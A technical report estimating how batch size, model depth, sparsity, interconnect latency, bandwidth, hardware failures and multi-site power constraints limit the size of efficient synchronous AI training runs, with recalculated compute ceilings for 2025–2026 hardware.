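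Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 to 120 billion tokens with AdamW, at a constant learning rate and with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Early in training, the smaller batches needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as the theory predicts, but later the larger batches needed fewer. Each target loss had a minimum batch size below which training would never reach it, and both this minimum and the optimal size rose as the target loss fell.

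Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for all batch sizes. Small batches normally need a lower rate, so part of the large batches' advantage may come from a rate that suited them better. In a larger test, raising the batch size in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower training loss than a constant 4 million.

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives the best batch size schedule for any given learning-rate schedule. The derivation strictly applies only to simpler, convex problems, but it predicted the loss curves of real language models well. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the best batch size is constant. If the learning rate stays constant for 90 percent of the run and then falls, the batch should start at about half its average size and grow to 2.3 times the average. Such schedules improved compute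 efficiency by 6 to 15 percent in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues tested whether an increase in batch size could replace the fall in the learning rate during training. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model in nine pairs of runs. In each pair, one run lowered the learning rate and the other raised the batch size, so that both had the same ratio of learning rate to batch size at every step. Lowering the learning rate gave the better result in all nine pairs. Batch-size schedules make a run somewhat shorter or better, but they don't change how batch size grows from one model generation to the next.

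### Muon and larger batches

Nearly all these measurements used Adam or AdamW, and a different optimizer could shift the whole curve. The main candidate is Muon, introduced in 2024, which adjusts the update for each weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* cites a 2025 paper from Essential AI as showing that Muon allows larger batches.

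*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for MuonH, a variant of Muon that also keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. The experiment trained a model with 208 million parameters on 10.4 billion tokens at four batch sizes, with a separate learning-rate search at each. The best loss changed by no more than 0.001 between 256,000 and 1 million tokens per batch, and the difference was still within 0.004 at 2 million.

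A loss difference of 0.004 at this scale is equivalent to 2 or 3 percent more data, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula. Zhang and colleagues' law for Adam predicts that batches of just 0.9 million tokens would require 20 percent more data. MuonH therefore seems to tolerate batches several times as large. However, the two experiments used different text and models, and the MuonH tests included no AdamW runs over the same range of batch sizes. The MuonH tests also covered only one amount of data, so they can't show whether Muon changes the exponent or only multiplies the batch size by a constant. A constant factor of three would raise both ceilings about ninefold, but a change in the exponent would have a much larger effect.

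Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that second-order optimizers, which use information about curvature, would ever be practical for frontier runs. That doubt now looks too strong, because Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, has trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, which the hypersphere paper classifies as a second-order method.

### Batch sizes in published runs

Li and colleagues collected the batch sizes that developers have disclosed for large models. The table lists the largest batch each run reached.

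| Model | Largest batch (tokens) | How the batch changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 3.2 million | Rose from 32,000 early in training |
| Gopher 280B | 6 million | Doubled midway |
| PaLM 540B | 4.2 million | Doubled twice |
| GLM-130B | 8.7 million | Rose over the first 2.5 percent of the data |
| Llama 3 405B | 16 million | Doubled twice |
| Kimi K2 | 67 million | Constant |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 75.5 million | Rose from a smaller size |
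| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 94.4 million | Rose from a smaller size |

GPT-3's batch size is a little below the 4.2 million tokens that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used as their anchor, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro's is more than 20 times the anchor. Three of these models used batches larger than 27 million tokens, the most the baseline allows for a dense run at 2e28 FLOP. One of them, Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, a seventeenth of what that run would need.

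Llama 3 405B is the fairest comparison because it is dense, like the models in the baseline. Its schedule implies about 16 trillion training tokens and 4e25 FLOP. For that much compute, the baseline rule gives a batch of 9.5 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' law gives 28 million. Meta ended training with a batch of 16 million, between the two. But a developer's choice of batch size doesn't establish the critical batch size, because Meta may have had no reason to go higher, and another developer may have knowingly wasted some data to finish sooner.

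Kimi K2 used more than twice the batch size that Zhang and colleagues' law allows for its number of training tokens. On their curve, a batch that large would require about 50 percent more tokens than the minimum. Moonshot may have accepted some of that waste, but the Muon optimizer or the model's mixture-of-experts design may also have reduced it.

The formula for the ceilings divides a sparse model's batch size by the square root of its sparsity factor. If DeepSeek-V4 Pro is about as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, whose factor was about 19, its batch of 94.4 million tokens is equivalent to about 22 million in a dense model, which is still more than five times the anchor.

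### The ceilings under other batch laws

When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' batch-size law into its simulator, utilization began to fall at about 3e30 FLOP. With DeepSeek's law, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got a threshold of 3e33 FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Both thresholds are higher than the exponents alone would suggest. Switching from the baseline exponent to DeepSeek's raises the threshold by about three orders of magnitude in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, but by more than five in the simulator.

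Most of the difference probably comes from the starting batch size. For a run that uses GPT-3's compute and follows the Chinchilla rule, Zhang and colleagues' law gives a batch of 7.8 million tokens and DeepSeek's gives 14 million, compared with 4 million in the formula. The next table uses each law's own starting value, and its results are within a factor of about three of the simulated ones.

| Batch law | Cliff, formula (FLOP) | Cliff, simulator (FLOP) | Latency wall, formula (FLOP) |
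|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, power 1/6 of compute | 4e28 | 2e28 | 7e31 |
| Constant 17 million tokens | 2e28 | | 4e30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2e30 | 3e30 | 9e33 |
| *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* | 2e30 | | 4e34 |
| DeepSeek | 1e33 | 3e33 | 9e37 |

The second row assumes that Merrill and colleagues' plateau is permanent and that models keep getting deeper. The cliff still stays where Epoch AI puts it, because the plateau is four times as high as the old anchor, but the latency wall falls to about a fifth of its original value.

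Under the two middle laws, data movement makes dense training inefficient at a few times 1e30 FLOP. A run that large would cost several trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so if either law holds that far, developers will run out of money first.

None of the experiments comes close to these scales. Zhang and colleagues' largest runs used about 25 billion tokens and 2e20 FLOP. A Chinchilla-style run at 3e30 FLOP would need about 130,000 times as many tokens and nearly 20 billion times as much compute. The largest model in *Power Lines* was trained on about 99 billion tokens using about 2e21 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute at even the original cliff. When DeepSeek published its law, the largest known training runs used no more than about 5e25 FLOP. The 3e33 FLOP figure therefore extrapolates the law at least 60-million-fold, and probably much further, since developers fit such laws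 on small runs.

Disclosed batch sizes are already close to what the smaller of these runs would need. To match Zhang and colleagues' law, a dense run at 2e28 FLOP would need about 105 million tokens per batch, and DeepSeek has already trained a model, probably a sparse one, with 94 million. At 3e30 FLOP, the same law gives 340 million, which is moderately larger than current batches. At 3e33 FLOP, DeepSeek's law gives 26 billion tokens per batch, more than Zhang and colleagues used in any entire training run.

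## How newer models and hardware change the estimates (2025 to 2026)

Besides batch size, the ceilings depend on depth, sparsity, latency and bandwidth. Measured latencies have changed the estimates little since November 2024, and the evidence on depth is too inconsistent to support a single value. Larger groups of closely linked GPUs matter more. Under the 2024 formula, Nvidia's 72-GPU racks raise the bandwidth limit on efficient dense training from 2e28 to about 3e29 FLOP. The recalculated ceilings below are based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas with newer inputs, and were not published by them or by Epoch AI.

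### Depth of published models

The depth trend in the 2024 estimates, layers = 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27, comes from dense models with up to about 16 billion parameters. The table applies it to larger models with published layer counts. DeepSeek-V3's total excludes a separate 14-billion-parameter module for predicting extra tokens, which Nvidia's figure of 685 billion includes.

| Model | Parameters, total / active | Actual layers | Trend, from total | Trend, from active |
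|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion, dense | 80 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion, dense | 126 | 120 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 / 37 billion | 61 | 137 | 63 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 / 32 billion | 61 | 155 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 / 17 billion | 48 | 120 | 51 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 / 5.1 billion | 36 | 86 | 37 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 / 32 billion | 92 | 116 | 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 / 22 billion | 94 | 104 | 55 |

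The trend's predicted depth for Llama 3 405B is only 5 percent too low, even though the model is about 25 times as large as the largest one used to fit the trend. Four of the six mixture-of-experts models have almost exactly the depth the trend predicts from their active parameters (those used for a given token). The other two, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B, are much deeper. Zhipu AI made GLM-4.5 narrower and deeper after finding that deeper models reasoned better.

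Sparse models therefore tend to have fewer layers than dense models trained with the same compute. Kimi K2 used about ten times the training compute of GPT-3 but has 61 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulator already accounts for this.

### Trading depth for width

Developers often scale width and depth in fixed proportion, but according to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory can't show that this makes the best use of compute.

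*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives a simple argument for a fixed ratio. It divides the part of the loss that depends on model size into two terms, one inversely proportional to the width m and the other to the number of layers ℓ:

size-related loss = c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

A transformer with width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the loss is lowest when its width term is twice its depth term, which happens at m/ℓ = c_m / (2c_ℓ). This ratio doesn't change with model size, so depth should grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. The models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained are close to the predicted shape.

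The same law gives a rough estimate of how much more compute a shallower model needs to reach the same loss. Halving the depth at a fixed number of parameters doubles the depth term and divides the width term by √2, which raises the size-related loss by 14 percent. If size and data contribute equally to the reducible loss, the total reducible loss rises by 7 percent. Reducible loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, so making up the difference takes about 1.5 times as much compute. The ceiling rises fourfold, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the depth. Cutting the depth to a third raises the ceiling ninefold and requires 2.9 times as much compute. Further cuts increase the compute requirement by a larger factor than they raise the ceiling, so under this law a developer can gain only about a factor of three in effective compute by making a model shallower.

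The law also weakens the earlier calculation in which a 120-layer model at the latency wall kept improving as it got wider. That calculation assumed that a model's shape has no effect on its loss. If the depth term is real, it sets a minimum loss for any given number of layers.

Other studies favor wide models more strongly. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the best depth grows as compute to the power 0.12 and the best width as compute to the power 0.34. At the largest size, a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer one. The deeper model had 7 percent fewer parameters, but by Besiroglu and colleagues' formula this difference accounts for only about 0.005 nats of the gap. The rest could come from depth or from training settings that suited the shallower model better.

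Fahim and Karim's exponents are hard to reconcile with the Chinchilla rule. The number of parameters is proportional to depth times the square of width, so their exponents imply that it grows as compute to the power 0.80, while the Chinchilla rule gives 0.50. Their exponents also imply that depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.15. If the number of parameters instead follows the Chinchilla rule, depth grows as compute to the power 0.075.

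The most extreme result comes from particle physics. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) finds that the best ratio of width to depth grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, which implies that the best depth doesn't grow with model size. It also notes that deeper networks take longer to train than shallower ones with the same theoretical compute.

The next table recalculates the ceilings with each depth law, keeping the baseline batch growth and 2024 hardware.

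| Depth law | Depth grows with compute to the power | Utilization cliff (FLOP) | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 0.17 | 2e28 | 2e31 |
| Trend in Hoffmann and colleagues' models | 0.135 | 4e28 | 7e31 |
| Fahim and Karim, adjusted to the Chinchilla rule | 0.075 | 2e29 | 1e33 |
| Particle-physics models | 0 | 5e30 | 2e35 |

The first two rows have the best support, because they agree with language models that developers have trained at scale. The last row would matter a great deal if it applied to language models, but the physics models learn from very different data. None of these studies compared shapes near frontier scale.

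### Sparse models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert receives only part of the batch. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of its 384 routed experts, so an expert receives on average one token in 48. An H100 server needs about 591 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy, so giving every expert that many would take a group of about 28,000 tokens. A larger batch makes up for the smaller share each expert receives, if training can use a batch that large.

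Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas make both ceilings proportional to

(batch size / layers)² / sparsity factor

With a sparsity factor of 32, the ceilings fall to 1/32 of their dense value if the batch size stays the same. They don't change if the batch size grows with the square root of the sparsity factor, as the baseline assumes, and they rise 32-fold if it grows in proportion to the sparsity factor. The latest mixture-of-experts scaling law that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph knew of in 2024 used a fixed sparsity factor of 64, so it couldn't be used to determine how batch size grows with sparsity.

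Whether to divide by the sparsity factor also depends on how much data a sparse model needs. The formula assumes 20 training tokens for each parameter, including those a given token doesn't use. Kimi K2 was trained on 15 tokens per total parameter and about 480 per active parameter, so the assumption is close to what Moonshot did. If 20 tokens per active parameter were enough, the sparsity factor would drop out of the formulas, and a sparse model would have the same ceilings as a dense one.

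Published batch sizes show roughly what developers already achieve. Kimi K2's batch of 67 million tokens is 1.1 million tokens per layer. Dividing that by the square root of the model's sparsity factor gives a dense-model equivalent of about 190,000, compared with 40,000 in the 2024 formula. If larger models kept that ratio, the cliff on H100s would be at about 5e29 FLOP and the latency wall at about 5e32. Llama 3 405B ended training with 127,000 tokens per layer, which would put the cliff at 2e29 and the wall at 2e32. These ceilings may be too high because published batches may exceed the critical batch size.

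Sparsity also improves the model that a training run can produce within a given FLOP ceiling. In Moonshot's scaling experiments for Kimi K2, activating one expert in 48 instead of one in 8 reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.69.

### Latency inside a rack

Half of the 9 microseconds used to calculate the 2024 latency wall is an allowance for the all-reduce. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs joined by fast NVLink connections, has shortened the all-reduce.

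In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly GPUs in such a rack can complete an all-reduce. In most existing programs, every GPU waits at a barrier until all the others have signaled that their data are ready. Each barrier takes more than a microsecond, and many programs use two. The new programs remove the barriers. In one version, each GPU sends its data with a small flag that shows the receiver the data have arrived. On four GPUs, this version averaged 2.37 microseconds for small messages, compared with 11.0 microseconds for Nvidia's standard ring method.

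The hardware sets a minimum latency of about 1.4 microseconds. A GPU takes 0.31 microseconds to read from its L2 cache and 0.79 to write to another GPU's memory, and the receiving GPU takes another 0.31 to read the result. With 64 GPUs, the best programs took 2.4 microseconds, about 70 percent longer than this minimum.

Most of the improvement came from software. Nvidia reports that its new communication programs cut small-message latency by up to a factor of nine within one NVLink group. The newer chips may even have slightly higher latency. In *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports a best time of about 3 microseconds for an 8-byte all-reduce on eight B200s, compared with 2.3 on eight GPUs of the previous generation.

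The table recalculates the latency wall with these values and the other 2024 inputs.

| Case | Multiplication | All-reduce | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 estimate | 4.5 µs | 4.5 µs | 2e31 |
| GB200, 64 GPUs | 4.5 µs | 2.4 µs | 3e31 |
| GB200, hardware floor | 4.5 µs | 1.4 µs | 5e31 |
| GB200, hardware floor, instant multiplication | 0 | 1.4 µs | 8e32 |

The last row is a physical extreme for this hardware, but its gain is still smaller than the hundredfold gain in the 2024 scenario that divides all delays by ten. That scenario allows 0.9 microseconds for the multiplication and the exchange together, while the exchange alone takes at least 1.4 microseconds on a GB200.

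A run near the wall would also have to split each matrix over many more GPUs than one rack holds. In Epoch AI's August 2024 estimate, the 45 or so GPUs in each exchange are spread over about 16 nodes, and a multiplication with its exchange takes about 50 microseconds. With 72-GPU racks, the same GPUs would be spread over only five or six racks. If the part inside each rack takes 2.4 microseconds and the delays between nodes stay the same as in the August estimate, the total falls to about 34 microseconds. This raises the estimate's ceiling for exchanges between nodes from 7e30 to about 1.3e31 FLOP.

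Those delays may be too short for the largest clusters. In *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), Si, Balaji and colleagues describe Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs. Latency between racks in the same zone of a building is 7 times as high as inside a rack, and latency between zones is 15 times as high as inside a rack. The extra time comes from additional switches and longer cables, so faster GPUs won't remove it.

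### Bandwidth and the smallest efficient block

Based on arithmetic and network speed alone, the B200's limit is lower than the H100's, just as the H100's is lower than the A100's. An eight-GPU B200 server does arithmetic 2.3 times as fast as an H100 server, but its network connections are no faster. The smallest efficient block of weights therefore grows from 26,400 to 60,000 numbers on a side, and the limit falls to about a fifth of the H100's. Memory bandwidth has increased roughly in line with arithmetic speed, to up to 8 terabytes per second for each GPU, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

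Putting 72 GPUs in one NVLink group more than reverses this. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports that each GPU has 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction within the rack, 18 times the 50 gigabytes per second assumed here for its connection to other racks. The table treats the rack as one chip, as the 2024 calculation treated a server. It assumes 16-bit precision, batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, and uses the B200's rated speed in every Blackwell row.

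| System treated as one chip | Multiply-adds per second | Network (numbers per second) | Smallest block side | Time per multiplication | Bandwidth limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, 8 GPUs | 4.0e15 | 2.0e11 | 26,400 | 104 µs | 2e28 |
| B200 server, 8 GPUs | 9.0e15 | 2.0e11 | 60,000 | 225 µs | 4e27 |
| GB200 NVL72, 72 GPUs | 8.1e16 | 1.8e12 | 60,000 | 25 µs | 3e29 |
| NVL72 with links between racks twice as fast | 8.1e16 | 3.6e12 | 30,000 | 6 µs | 5e30 |

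The smallest block has the same dimensions for a B200 server and an NVL72 rack, because the rack has nine times the server's arithmetic and network speed. But nine times as many GPUs share each block, so the largest efficient model has nine times the parameters and takes 81 times the compute. Each GPU in the rack holds a piece of the block about 7,100 numbers on a side. NVLink can keep up as long as the piece is at least about 3,300 on a side, so it isn't the bottleneck.

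A run at 3e29 FLOP would need about 19 million of these GPUs for three months at full speed. Each multiplication would last 25 microseconds, so delays of several microseconds would take up a noticeable share of the time. In the last row, where the links are as fast as those Nvidia offers with its later GB300 racks, a multiplication would take less than the 9 microseconds allowed for latency. The latency limit on efficient training, about 3e30 FLOP, would then apply before the bandwidth limit.

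Adding up numbers inside the network switches would help most on the links between racks. Within a rack, bandwidth is already sufficient in the calculation above, so faster addition there shortens delays without raising the bandwidth limit. Nvidia's software turns on in-switch addition by default on NVLink systems that support it, and Shen and colleagues found that it helps more as the number of GPUs grows.

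Faster arithmetic without faster data movement can still lower the limit on training size. Verda's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports particularly large improvements for 4-bit formats in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. A developer who trained with 4-bit arithmetic but still exchanged 16-bit activations and gradients would need larger blocks to keep the chips busy, and so would reach the cliff at a smaller training size.

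Google's TPUs connect far more chips directly, with 9,216 in a pod of Ironwood TPUs, released in 2025. According to Google's specifications, each Ironwood chip performs about 1.15e15 multiply-adds per second at 16-bit precision and receives up to 600 gigabytes per second from its neighbors. If every link stayed busy, the smallest block for one chip would be about 5,100 numbers on a side, and the limit would be about 1e30 FLOP. That limit is probably too high, because an exchange along one direction of the pod's grid uses only some of the links. With half the bandwidth, the limit falls to 6e28 FLOP. A run at 1e30 FLOP would also have to split each matrix over about 17,000 chips, more than a pod holds.

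### Utilization on about 100,000 GPUs

Meta has tested synchronous training on 98,000 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training a dense model with several trillion parameters on 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs in four buildings. Each GPU performed about 450 trillion FLOP per second, or 45 percent of its 16-bit peak, and a step took about 20 seconds. For comparison, *RAPID-LLM* (2025) gives a utilization of about 38 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. The two runs used different models and software, but utilization didn't fall sharply with six times as many GPUs.

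The theory predicts this result, but the test doesn't show where the cliff lies. Three months at the speed of Meta's test would come to 3.5e26 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the compute at the original cliff. The test also used a large batch. If the model had three trillion parameters, the speed and step time imply about 49 million tokens per batch, more than three times what the baseline rule gives for a run of that size.

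Communication already takes up some of the training time at these scales. Si and colleagues replaced Nvidia's communication software with their own, which shortened the training steps of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12 percent.

Hardware failures took up much more time. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU stops the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs and measured recovery times of up to 10 minutes. Recoveries that long would leave only 44 percent of the time for training, partly because restarting takes longer on a larger cluster. Setting up connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

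Their alternative removes only the group of 8,192 GPUs that contains the failure. The other 11 groups keep training, and the repaired group copies their current weights when it returns. When the team shut down one group in the test, the whole cluster stalled for about three minutes in total. The team calculates that this method would raise useful training time, or goodput, from 44 to 80 percent. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, removing and restoring groups had no lasting effect on model quality.

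The estimate of one failure every 18 minutes may be too pessimistic. Meta's runs on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which scales to one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, ordinary recovery would leave about 80 percent of the time for training, and the new method would leave about 93 percent.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to manage failures, but a run at the H100's utilization cliff would need about 2.5 million GPUs. Scaling Meta's two failure rates to that many GPUs gives one failure every 43 seconds to two minutes, so the next failure would usually come before the cluster had recovered from the last. Unless hardware becomes more reliable or recovery much faster, failures would stop such a run before data movement slowed it down.

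## One synchronous run across many sites (2024 to 2026)

A run at the H100's utilization cliff would need about 2.5 million GPUs, and a developer might struggle to power them all in one place. Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that each H100 needs 1,700 watts of installed capacity, including cooling and supporting equipment. The run would therefore need 4.3 gigawatts (GW), nearly two thirds of the capacity of the largest US power station, the Grand Coulee Dam. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some locations could support a 1 GW data center but that a site for a 5 GW one would be hard to find.

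A developer could avoid this problem by splitting the run among smaller sites in different parts of the grid. The sites would have to exchange gradients at every step, over cables hundreds or thousands of kilometers long. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that a 10 GW run could be split this way with little loss of speed. The result depends heavily on batch size. No developer has publicly described a frontier run spread over such distances.

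### Why data parallelism suits long distances

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. Two sites can swap partial results in half a round trip, or about 10 milliseconds, which is thousands of times as long as an all-reduce inside a rack.

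Tensor parallelism between the two cities would require about four exchanges per layer in each step, so a model with 100 layers would need about 400, adding at least four seconds to every step. Data parallelism needs only one gradient exchange per step, so the distance adds about 10 milliseconds. Nvidia therefore keeps tensor and expert parallelism within a site and uses data or pipeline parallelism between sites.

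*Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) describes tests with two versions of GPT-2 on ordinary GPUs, with network delays of tens of milliseconds between them. The models trained fastest with plans that combined pipeline parallelism with splitting individual layers across GPUs, and plain data parallelism was slower. Both models have under a billion parameters, so the result may not apply at the frontier.

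Data parallelism also works with sites of different sizes. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of one campus with 100,000 GPUs and another with 75,000. The smaller campus would process about three quarters as many tokens per step, and the combined gradient would be a weighted average. Each site still needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model.

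### The 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* places 23 data centers near gas-fired power stations in the eastern United States. Each station has between 300 and 800 megawatts of spare capacity, because many run mainly when demand peaks. The station with the most, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2 percent of what it could in a year. Epoch AI uses these stations to indicate where power might be available and doesn't expect that all of them could supply a data center.

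A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs needs about 196 kilowatts, including overhead, so 10 GW would supply about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Their combined peak speed at 8-bit precision is about 1.8e22 FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilization, they would perform about 5e28 FLOP in 100 days.

Epoch AI spends this compute on a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens:

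compute = 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion = 4.8e28 FLOP

That is 500 tokens per active parameter, about the same ratio as Kimi K2's. At the 20 bytes per parameter of the Falcon run, one copy of the model and the data structures used to train it would take 1.4 petabytes. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the pooled memory of one such rack as over 14 terabytes. A copy would therefore fit into about 100 of the roughly 1,500 racks at the smallest site in the design.

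For the batch size, Epoch AI extrapolates the square-root law from *Power Lines* and gets 1.1 billion tokens. The time per step follows:

steps = 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion = 1.8 million

time per step = 100 days / 1.8 million = 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI wants the exchange between sites to take no more than 5 percent of this, or about 240 milliseconds.

Before the exchange, the chips within each site add up their gradients, so that only one copy has to leave the site. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber connects the 23 sites. For each slice of the gradient, partial sums travel around the ring in both directions until they meet, and the total then travels back out to every site. The whole exchange takes as long as one trip around the ring, plus the time needed to send the data:

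fiber delay = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

transfer = 72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 petabits per second = 192 milliseconds

The transfer time is based on each link carrying 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction. Switches add only about 28 microseconds per site. The total is about 216 milliseconds, or 4.5 percent of a step, so the run would take about 105 days instead of 100. Epoch AI assumes the chips are idle during the exchange, but much of it could overlap with the backward pass.

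The estimated fiber delay may be too low, because cables rarely run straight. Nvidia's 21-millisecond round trip is about twice what 1,000 kilometers of straight fiber would give. If the ring's fiber delay also doubled, the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, which is at Epoch AI's limit.

A link of 6 Pbps has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Each pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so a link needs about 120 pairs. The estimated costs are modest:

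| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the cable | 4,800 km × $53,000 | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | 4,800 km × $6,700 | $32 million |
| Switches | 23 sites × about 240 × $21,600 | $120 million |
| Network, total | | about $410 million |
| Data center construction | 7.4 GW for computing equipment × $12 million per megawatt | about $90 billion |
| Racks | 51,000 × $3 million | about $150 billion |

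The network would add less than half a percent to the construction cost. More than half of the network's cost is for digging, so extra bandwidth is cheap when a developer is already laying cable. Patel and colleagues similarly estimate that 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than 200 pairs.

### What happens with smaller batches

The amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model, not the batch. If the batch were a tenth the size, each step would take only 0.48 seconds, but the exchange would still take 216 milliseconds. The table repeats the calculation for other batch sizes, with the same model, tokens and network.

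| Batch size (tokens) | Basis | Steps | Computing time per step | Exchange, as share of computing time | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | Epoch AI's design | 1.8 million | 4.8 s | 4.5% | 105 days |
| 276 million | Zhang and colleagues' law | 7.2 million | 1.2 s | 18% | 118 days |
| 110 million | One tenth of the design | 18 million | 0.48 s | 45% | 145 days |
| 17 million | Merrill and colleagues' plateau | 118 million | 0.07 s | 294% | 394 days |

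The batch size in the third row is close to current practice, slightly above DeepSeek-V4 Pro's largest. With batches of 110 million, the fiber delay alone would use up the 5 percent allowance, so no amount of bandwidth could meet Epoch AI's target without overlap. Links of 20 Pbps would still reduce the exchange from 45 to 17 percent of the computing time. But two such links would take 40 of the smallest site's 44 Pbps, leaving little for traffic within the site.

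The batch of 1.1 billion tokens is a long extrapolation, because Epoch AI applies the law to 20,000 times as many tokens as the largest model in *Power Lines* was trained on.

Even if the law holds, a batch smaller than 1.1 billion tokens would finish the run sooner. At the critical batch size, as *Power Lines* defines it, about half of the 2,000 trillion tokens would serve only to reduce the number of steps. On the same trade-off curve, batches of about 235 million tokens would reach the same loss with roughly 1,200 trillion tokens. The run would take 74 days instead of 105, with 61 days of computation and 13 days of waiting for the network.

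If the critical batch size really is 110 million tokens, choosing the best batch size would shorten the 145-day run by only about five days. The time lost to distance therefore depends on how large the critical batch size is at this scale, which nobody has measured.

### The ceilings that remain

Epoch AI assumes that engineers have solved coordination within each site. Spreading the chips over 23 sites therefore eases the power limit but leaves the utilization cliff and the latency wall in place, so it doesn't increase the number of chips that can usefully work on one batch.

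The design's 5e28 FLOP is above the original cliff of 2e28 for dense models on H100s, but slightly below the 7e28 cliff for sparse models. The design uses GB200 racks, which should move the cliff to larger runs. Epoch AI bases its 30 percent utilization on past training runs, all much smaller, and doesn't calculate the utilization a run of this size would achieve.

Distance can also lower the latency wall, because it delays every step. In Epoch AI's November 2024 example, the shortest possible step takes 4.3 milliseconds. Adding 24 milliseconds of fiber delay would reduce the ceiling from 2e31 to about 4e29 FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth between the sites. In the August 2024 example with exchanges inside a node, the batches are larger and the shortest step takes 0.11 seconds, so the same delay would reduce the ceiling only from 6e31 to about 4e31 FLOP.

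### How much bandwidth developers can get

In an August 2024 report, Epoch AI considered a longer loop of 11,000 kilometers, joining the main US data center regions. It assumed that each exchange takes two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens and a model sized by the Chinchilla rule, the fiber delay alone would limit training to about 6e31 FLOP.

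Bandwidth sets a lower limit. In the 2024 calculation, each link carries the gradient twice in 8-bit numbers, so a step takes at least

exchange time = 16 × N / bandwidth + 110 milliseconds

where N is the number of parameters and bandwidth is in bits per second. A larger model takes longer to exchange and also needs more steps. When the transfer takes much longer than the fiber delay, the largest possible run is therefore about

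compute = 0.375 × run time × batch size × bandwidth

A single data center switch in 2024 could carry 51.2 terabits per second, enough for a run of about 3e28 FLOP in 300 days. Epoch AI expected switches to become much faster and developers to use 8 to 32 of them per link, which would give 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030. That bandwidth would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP over two to nine months.

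These figures are upper limits, because they are calculated as if communication could fill the whole run. In the 2025 design, communication takes about 5 percent of the time. It reaches its target with bandwidth near the low end of the 2024 forecast, mainly because its batches are 18 times as large.

Patel and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect about 5 Pbps between campuses in the same region and 1 Pbps between regions in the near future. They expected latency to eventually become the main limit. A round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States takes at least 43 milliseconds, which they considered hard to overcome with standard synchronous training. However, a 43-millisecond delay is less than 1 percent of a 4.8-second step.

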